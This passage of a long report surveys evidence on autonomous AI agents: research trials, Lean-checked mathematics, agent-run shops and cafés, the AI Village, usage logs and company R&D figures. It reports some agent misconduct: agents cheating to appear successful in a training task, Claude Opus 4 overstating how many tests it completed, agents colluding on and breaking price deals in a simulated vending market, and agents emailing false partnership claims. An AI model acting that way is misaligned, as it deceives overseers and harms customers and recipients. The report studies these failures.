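To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's poor results, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a new review. The agent spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contained nothing new. However, it found and used a real dataset whose contents had changed over time or between places, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

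The two models mismanaged their budgets in opposite ways, but their research failed for much the same reasons, so a fault in one scaffold is an unlikely explanation. The shared failure is weaker evidence about agents in general because it covers a single question.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them less open to a different approach. But any reader can check many of their complaints, such as the missing figures and the leap from a few failed tests to a general claim. The personality paper had no charts in its main text, whereas its graders' own paper had 15 figures.

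The agents had six days, compared with months for the original authors. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents didn't use all the time they had. They also disclose that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. The questions came from papers aimed at a top conference, and agents might do better on routine extensions of existing work.

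The results cover models from mid-2026. The team couldn't properly test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the trial with more papers and newer models. The closest evidence on a newer model comes from Epoch AI's October test, in which GPT-6 Astra also did sound engineering but showed poor judgement when it mistook a limit in its own experiment for a discovery.

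### The same agent with and without guidance

An experiment from March 2026 compares autonomous and guided research more directly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked Claude Code and Codex to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Papailiopoulos, report that both agents failed when working alone and cheated to appear successful. Claude Code succeeded with a person guiding it, and the network it trained could carry out multi-step computations that were not in its training data.

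Claude Code could evidently do the technical work, since it did so in the guided run. The person supplied something the agent lacked on its own, but a single comparison can't show what that was. The person may have contributed the decisive idea, or may only have rejected a fake result and sent the agent back to work, in which case a better automatic check might have been enough. Either way, the agent did not complete the project end to end.

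The task also had a fairly clear standard, which was whether the network computed the right answer. The autonomous agents still failed, which suggests that an unclear goal is not the only obstacle to open-ended research.

### Mathematics and its proof checkers

Mathematics has an unusually strong way to check answers to open questions. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the software checks that each step follows from the ones before, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. An agent can therefore try thousands of ideas without anyone having to read the failed attempts.

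Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A small mistake in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving, so people still have to make the kind of judgement that the shadow evaluations tested, unless the problem is already famous.

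FrontierMath Erdős avoids that last difficulty by using 68 open problems. It is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician known for posing such problems. In a run with a fixed budget, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or about 3%. Even this low rate can be valuable, because nobody had solved these problems before and a formal check can reject wrong proofs with little effort.

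OpenAI has since published far more results. In October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts with Lean proofs deserve much more trust, because a specialist mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. For the others, someone has to follow the whole argument, and finding one false step in a fluent proof can take a long time. Those manuscripts aren't completed research until someone has checked them this way.

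The total of 722 is not a success rate either, because it leaves out the problems that the model tried and failed to solve. How much of the work was autonomous also depends on who chose the problems and who selected the results. A mathematician who picks a problem that is solvable but still hard enough to matter has already made an important contribution, which a Lean proof does not record.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

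Credit is even harder to assign in laboratory science. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Claude may have seen something in the findings that the group had missed, or it may have restated what the group already knew. A laboratory test can confirm that the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but it can't show where the idea came from. Tracing the idea would require a full record of what people gave Claude, what they knew at the time and what Claude added. In a shadow evaluation, the researchers keep their findings from the agent until it has finished, so anything it discovers is its own or comes from published work.

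## Running shops, raising money and other goals in the real world

Running a shop has no end point, unlike getting an app into the App Store. Whoever runs it has to keep making good decisions for as long as it stays open. Sales figures are a slow and ambiguous guide, and lost money is hard to recover. Customers, suppliers and staff have their own interests, and some of them haggle or lie.

Since 2025, Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has put agents in charge of several real businesses, and an organisation called AI Digest has given groups of agents goals such as raising money for charity. The agents hired staff, obtained permits and sold goods, but people often had to step in, and the only business with a reported profit had a lot of human help.

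### A shop in an office fridge

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for several weeks. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, and the staff posed as the wholesaler without telling it.

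Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful goods. But it lost money. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. When an office joke made metal cubes popular, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

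Claudius also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so Claudius had to rely on its own notes for anything older. Anthropic considers learning and memory major problems in this trial. It also suspects that training models to be helpful assistants makes them too willing to grant customers' requests.

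One strange failure began on 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the morning of 1 April, it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

### New models, tools and procedures

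Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. It still had to ask a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the most effective changes. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The better results are weaker evidence of what an agent can do from a goal alone, because people had used the first shop's failures to identify the missing steps and had written them into the agent's instructions.

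A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour refused just over 100 requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, the agent it supervised. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

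We cannot tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept altering the set-up while the shop was running. Staff, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Some of the metal cubes became profitable partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

### Customers who lie

In another trick, an Anthropic employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that staff had elected a man called Mihir to run the business. The people overseeing the project had to restore Seymour to the post. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

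Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. Kapoor and colleagues report that the reporters could still talk the agent into giving away all its products.

Thin margins make this kind of mistake expensive. If an item costs $8 and sells for $10, giving one away cancels the profit on four sales. The mistakes that dishonest customers cause also aren't random, unlike the errors in the formulas for long tasks. Someone who finds a trick that works can repeat it and tell others, so an agent that handles 99% of honest requests correctly may still lose its entire stock in an afternoon. Anthropic's results fit this pattern, since Claudius became much better at ordinary sales between the two phases but remained easy to fool.

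Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the agents in the company's other real deployments had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that its one instruction was to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural.

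Luna also hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). This protects the workers from Luna's mistakes, but it also means that people handle some of an employer's responsibilities on the agent's behalf.

Luna's shop did badly in its opening weeks. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. It also failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days. The shop lost $13,000 in its first month. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a visitor in April finding no price tags, no sign outside and far too many candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders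 thought this unlikely.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited in September, when the store's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell the reporter a drink, so the reporter had to order it by telephone from Luna, the AI running the store. Luna at first mistook the request for a lollipop order.

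Carson told IEEE Spectrum that he felt almost as if he were running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, and the human staff do the physical work. Carson doesn't always go when Luna sends him to look for something in the back room, because that could leave the shop unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still considers it a decent manager because it is flexible when staff need time off.

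In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and had given the employee warnings and extra training, but it lost track of the policy and took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. People also did the hardest part, which was noticing that the decision was overdue. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

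### Fewer than ten purchases a day

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Its AI manager, Mona, ran at first on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up.

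Mona was much worse at the daily routine. It ordered too much bread on some days and none on others, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames some of the excess on Mona's limited context window, because earlier orders dropped out of it.

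The café still wasn't profitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. A Vietnamese report, Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), offers one explanation. Over the summer Mona saw that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and people who came in for lunch walked out. By then Mona was running on a newer OpenAI model.

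If that account is accurate, Mona reacted to the feedback that was easiest to see. Staff can count unsold pastries at closing time, but sales records don't show customers who leave without buying anything.

Sales this low also make it hard to learn from experience. Suppose the café averages nine purchases a day and Mona makes a change that raises the average by a fifth. If purchases arrive at random, Mona would need about seven weeks of sales figures from before the change and seven from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Karpathy's autoresearch agent, by comparison, got clear results from 700 experiments in two days.

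### A simulated year

Simulation removes most of this delay. Before the office shop opened, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs the machine for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

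Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, assuming earnings of about $206 a day for 302 days. Epoch AI notes that even the best models reach only a small fraction of that. Because the estimate was calculated without having a person play the simulation, it shows how much the agents could improve but not how they compare with an ordinary manager.

Andon Labs also ran a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed rival machines on the same simulated street. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of $63,000, but the comparison is unfair because the three machines competed for customers. The agents could email one another and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum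 price and then undercut it. Real shopkeepers who fixed prices this way would risk prosecution, which a final balance doesn't reflect.

The simulation also has no floor for Luna to misread and no employees to schedule. Its customers can cause only the problems its designers thought of, whereas Anthropic's staff kept inventing new ones. An agent may also behave differently if it realises that the money isn't real. Even so, five runs under identical conditions allow a much fairer comparison between models than a single shop does.

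### The AI Village

AI Digest's AI Village project gives each agent a computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the other agents. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months, in which 19 models pursued 16 goals. The agents worked two hours each weekday at first and about four by the end of the year, and each goal took 20 to 80 hours. The table shows the clearest achievements.

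| Goal | Result | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | About $2,000 | Took an active part in the chat |
| Hold an event | 23 people came to a San Francisco park | Took an active part in the chat |
| Sell merchandise | $200 in sales | Could use the chat for the first part |
| Run an experiment on people | 39 participants, but no control condition | Stopped misleading claims about payment and ethics approval |
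| Build an audience for a blog | 98 subscribers in a week for the best blog | Supplied only the goal |

The agents became more independent after AI Digest closed the chat to people, but many of their customers and readers were viewers of the project, an audience that an unknown shop or blog wouldn't have had. The agents achieved the goal of running an experiment only in a narrow sense. They recruited 39 people but had no control condition, so they had nothing to compare the participants' responses with.

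Some of the agents' work relied on information they had made up. While they were organising the event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The agents all treated the list as real and lost more than eight hours as a result. Later, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote a website and a game. Most contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. AI Digest has since told agents not to send unsolicited messages.

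Agents also drifted away from their goals. In one case, they had to design a test of how well agents pursue open-ended goals and then take it themselves. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* reports that they spent about two weeks writing and editing documents until a staff member asked them to start doing things. That page, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, credits Claude Opus 4 with completing more than 50 of the tests, but Tekofsky reports that Opus 4 claimed this after doing only a fraction of them. An automated judge that relied on the agents' own reports could have made the same mistake.

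Agents improved noticeably during the year. o3 often abandoned its goal to work on spreadsheets and hallucinated that it had a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2 did neither. For two weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its own misplaced clicks for software faults that had trapped it. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for an online museum, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made eight, though these counts measure speed rather than quality. Tekofsky adds that even the later agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. The Village has continued into 2026 with newer models, which may no longer have these faults.

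### What one shop can show

These trials show that agents can hire staff, obtain permits and raise money. The shops in San Francisco and Stockholm both lost money, but two losses are too few to show that agents can't run a shop profitably. An agent that made half its businesses profitable would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time.

They also don't show that a person would have done better. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts Luna's rent at $7,500 a month. Luna estimates that the shop needs about $500 a day to break even, or roughly $15,000 a month. Many competent shopkeepers would struggle to earn that in their first months selling gifts on a high-rent street. The experiment itself also affects sales, because publicity brings in curious visitors, though having to buy a drink by telephone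 probably puts some of them off.

The agents' individual decisions are better evidence of their ability than their profits. Ordering eggs for a café without a stove and forgetting one's own attendance policy are mistakes regardless of how much a human manager would have earned. The same kinds of mistake, especially forgetting and giving in to customers, appeared in different businesses and with different models, so they are unlikely to be caused by one particular set-up. How often agents make them is less clear, because journalists are more likely to report mistakes, such as an order for 3,000 rubber gloves, than sensible decisions.

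Andon Labs may eventually have enough businesses to calculate a success rate. In September it opened its platform, Pion, to other people who want agents to run their companies, partly to collect results from many more experiments than it could run itself. That rate would be informative only if Andon Labs counted the businesses that closed and the owners recorded how often they stepped in. Comparing agents with people would also require human managers with the same budgets and similar premises, or at least human results on Vending-Bench under the same rules.

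## Records of agents in everyday use

Company logs cover millions of agent runs and show what people usually do with agents, which a few shops and software projects can't. Most of these runs are short, people are usually involved, and about half of the recorded activity is software work. AI companies also publish figures on their own research, where OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The companies produced most of these figures themselves, and outsiders can't check them.

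### How long agents run

The most detailed public study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the public API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software. The Claude Code data consists of whole sessions. The API data covers a wider range of uses but consists only of single actions, because Anthropic can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same job.

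Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch of work, or turn, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

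Most everyday use was therefore closer to a conversation than to a goal-only task. However, the study covers only interactive sessions, so it probably leaves out runs like Carlini's, in which a loop kept restarting the agent. It also predates several much stronger models. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that people use Claude Code an average of 20 hours a week, but those hours include time spent giving instructions and reading results.

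Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that habit and trust matter as well as ability. A comparison with METR's time horizons is weaker support, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. The longest turns lasted about 42 minutes, while METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at nearly five hours. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so there may be no gap.

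### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 40% chance of at least one interruption at the 5% rate and a 61% chance at the 9% rate.

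Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before the agent takes it, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how people supervise them.

On the API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands. Claude itself classified these actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

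### Why agents stop and people interrupt

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. The table gives the most common reasons, which Claude classified from a million turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
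| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly half of its stops, Claude offered a choice of approaches or asked for clarification, so it often treated the original instruction as insufficient. In another 23%, it asked for access or approval. A more capable agent would still need these whenever an account belongs to someone else or an action requires the owner's consent, as in the App Store trial.

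Counting interruptions is a poor way to measure failures, because at least 14% happened when people had enough help or wanted to take over the next step. It is also unclear whether Claude asked questions at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and it is hard to find cases in the logs where Claude guessed when it should have asked.

### Which kinds of work

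Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 API actions in Anthropic's sample. No other field, including customer service, sales and finance, accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting actions exaggerates software's lead, because coding involves many small steps. If a coding job took 100 actions and a customer service job took ten, software would account for 91% of the actions even if both jobs were equally common.

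Anthropic suggests that people trust agents with software because they can run the code to see whether it works, while checking legal, medical or financial work takes much more effort. But programmers also built these tools and were the first to use them widely, so software might still be the most common use even if it were harder to check.

Most of the recorded actions were low-risk. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic can't tell whether actions such as financial trades really took place, so some may have been simulated.

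Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude's success rate in ordinary use also fell as the time a person would need to do the task increased. This matches METR's tests but differs from the Remote Labor Index, perhaps because that index's mix of architecture, audio and design is broader than the range of work people ask Claude to do.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what agents do inside an AI company. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't require the agent to choose the question or work without help.

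An agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to coding agents and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. Outside readers can't tell whether people typically intervened to supply a password or to solve the problem.

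OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a second post on 18 November, estimates that from March to October the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Under Ord's half-life model, a success rate of 46% would fall to 21% on tasks twice as long. The higher estimate of 35% suggests that tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and the rates for different kinds of work support this. Two of the rates in the table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the post.

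| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

This order doesn't fit the rule that agents do best where a program can check the result. Agents do worst at code for serving models, though such code is fairly easy to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a 69% success rate for communication, which usually needs a human judge. But the tasks may differ in length, difficulty and standard of success. For example, a classifier can detect that code crashed, but it may count a slightly misleading summary as a success because nobody complained.

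Researchers also reported problems that success rates can miss. TechRadar adds that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that some researchers said agents lack research taste, which is consistent with the weak evaluation designs that Kinniment and colleagues found. Researchers working on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the post, they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex. One said that Codex had supplied key insights, and another said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

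Agents also did much more work in October, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. That month, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. At list prices, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day. These figures measure effort rather than results. A researcher with four agents running probably also watches each one less closely.

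### Anthropic's figures and METR's investigation

Anthropic reported in September that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so leading it is different from completing it alone. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude led, so the figure may contain errors about who contributed what.

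Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff from METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held around 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use for the work.

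METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before depends mostly on the company's version of Epoch AI's general index of ability. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests.

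METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The study provides evidence that agents make researchers faster, but little evidence of how often agents finish research alone.

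Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR collected these answers through informal polls and interviews. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected to a similar staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

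A 12-fold gain for individuals could still be compatible with a two-fold gain overall. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

A 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work makes the whole job about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2-fold. The slow part might be waiting for experiments or checking results. The employees may also have overestimated their gains, or the newest model may have arrived too late to affect most of the year's progress.

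Readers can't settle this from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR did not see significant bottlenecks to further progress, but according to the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

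METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators, using figures from the private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic also said the factor might plausibly be above two.

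### More code, few more releases

Anthropic's staff have run into a similar limit in programming. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code then became the constraint. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much of the work was autonomous, because it includes both code that Claude wrote from a person's detailed instructions and code it wrote from a goal alone.

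Studies outside the AI companies suggest that finished software doesn't increase at the same rate as code. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Someone still has to review and accept each one. If reviewers accepted half as large a share as before, the number of accepted changes would barely rise, and reviewers would have about twice as many proposals to read.

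Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Review is one likely reason for the gap, since a team that writes code faster still has to read it, test it and make sure the parts work together. Programmers may also be using agents for experiments they never meant to release, or splitting the same work into smaller changes, which raises activity without producing more. The lack of extra downloads suggests that user demand is a further limit, which faster review wouldn't remove.

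### Why usage records don't measure ability

An agent's success rate in everyday use depends on which tasks people choose to give it. Suppose an agent completes 80% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a fifth of its tasks are routine, its overall success rate is 24%. If half are routine, the rate is 45%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

This is almost the same as the rise OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its gain, and its September data give this some support. Technical help and monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November table, were among the uses that had grown most since January. However, researchers were also giving agents more long and high-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate and hidden some real improvement. Giving old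 and new models the same sample of tasks would separate improvements in the models from changes in the tasks.

Usage records also omit tasks that people didn't give to an agent because they expected it to fail. A company whose lawyers use agents only to format contracts might record a very high success rate for legal work, while one whose agents draft the contracts might record a lower rate.

A run without interruptions can also be wrong. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 runs go wrong, and users notice and interrupt 18 of them. Of the 82 uninterrupted runs, 12 are wrong, or about 15%. If users become busier and catch only six of the bad runs, the interruption rate drops from 18% to 6%, but 24 of the 94 uninterrupted runs are now wrong, or about 26%. The agent would look more reliable in the log, but only because users were checking it less carefully.

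At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that people intervened less merely because they had stopped checking. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it may miss the same errors as the agent that did the work.

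## Experiments on incomplete instructions

Usage logs record the questions an agent asked but not the ones it should have asked. To study both, several research groups have removed details from tasks with complete instructions and compared how agents perform with and without those details. Some also let the agent question a simulated user, a model that is given the complete instructions and answers from them.

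### Three kinds of gap

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) rate removed details by how easily an agent could recover them. In one task, the agent must calculate employees' April earnings from a file of attendance records and a document of salary rates, then save the names and total earnings in a new spreadsheet, april-payroll.xlsx.

If the request omits the name of the attendance file, the agent can find it by looking in the folder. If it omits the instruction to calculate earnings, the agent can reasonably assume it, because the spreadsheet still needs a "Total Earnings" column. But the agent can't look up a missing name for the new spreadsheet, because that file doesn't exist yet. A sensible guess might be good enough for a colleague who opens the folder, but if a payroll program requires an exact name, only the person who set the task can supply it.

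The kind of gap also depends on what the agent finds. If the folder contains two versions of the April attendance records, the agent may not be able to tell from the files which one to use. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes tasks like this, in which records conflict and the agent has to ask a simulated user. An assumption can also be wrong, as when the agent multiplies hours by pay rates and underpays staff because the company pays extra for overtime but the rates document doesn't mention it.

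### Removing details and asking for them back

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten 500 descriptions of real software faults. Agents worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a required exchange with a simulated user. The exchange raised success rates by up to 74% relative to the short description alone. With the exchange, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, but the weaker Llama 3.1 reached only 54%.

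The researchers had to make the exchange compulsory because the agents almost never asked questions otherwise. In a separate test, they mixed full and short descriptions and told agents that asking questions was critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions for 82% of the short descriptions and 3% of the full ones. Llama 3.1 asked for more than 90% of both, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These models are now old, but the test shows that an agent can be willing to ask questions without being able to recognise when information is missing.

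*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, found that asking more questions often didn't help and sometimes reduced success, because the answers added irrelevant information. Some questions, such as one about the internal state of a software component, were also useless because a typical user couldn't answer them. A small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions helped an agent as much as GPT-5 did, and asked an average of 3.0 questions per fault, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

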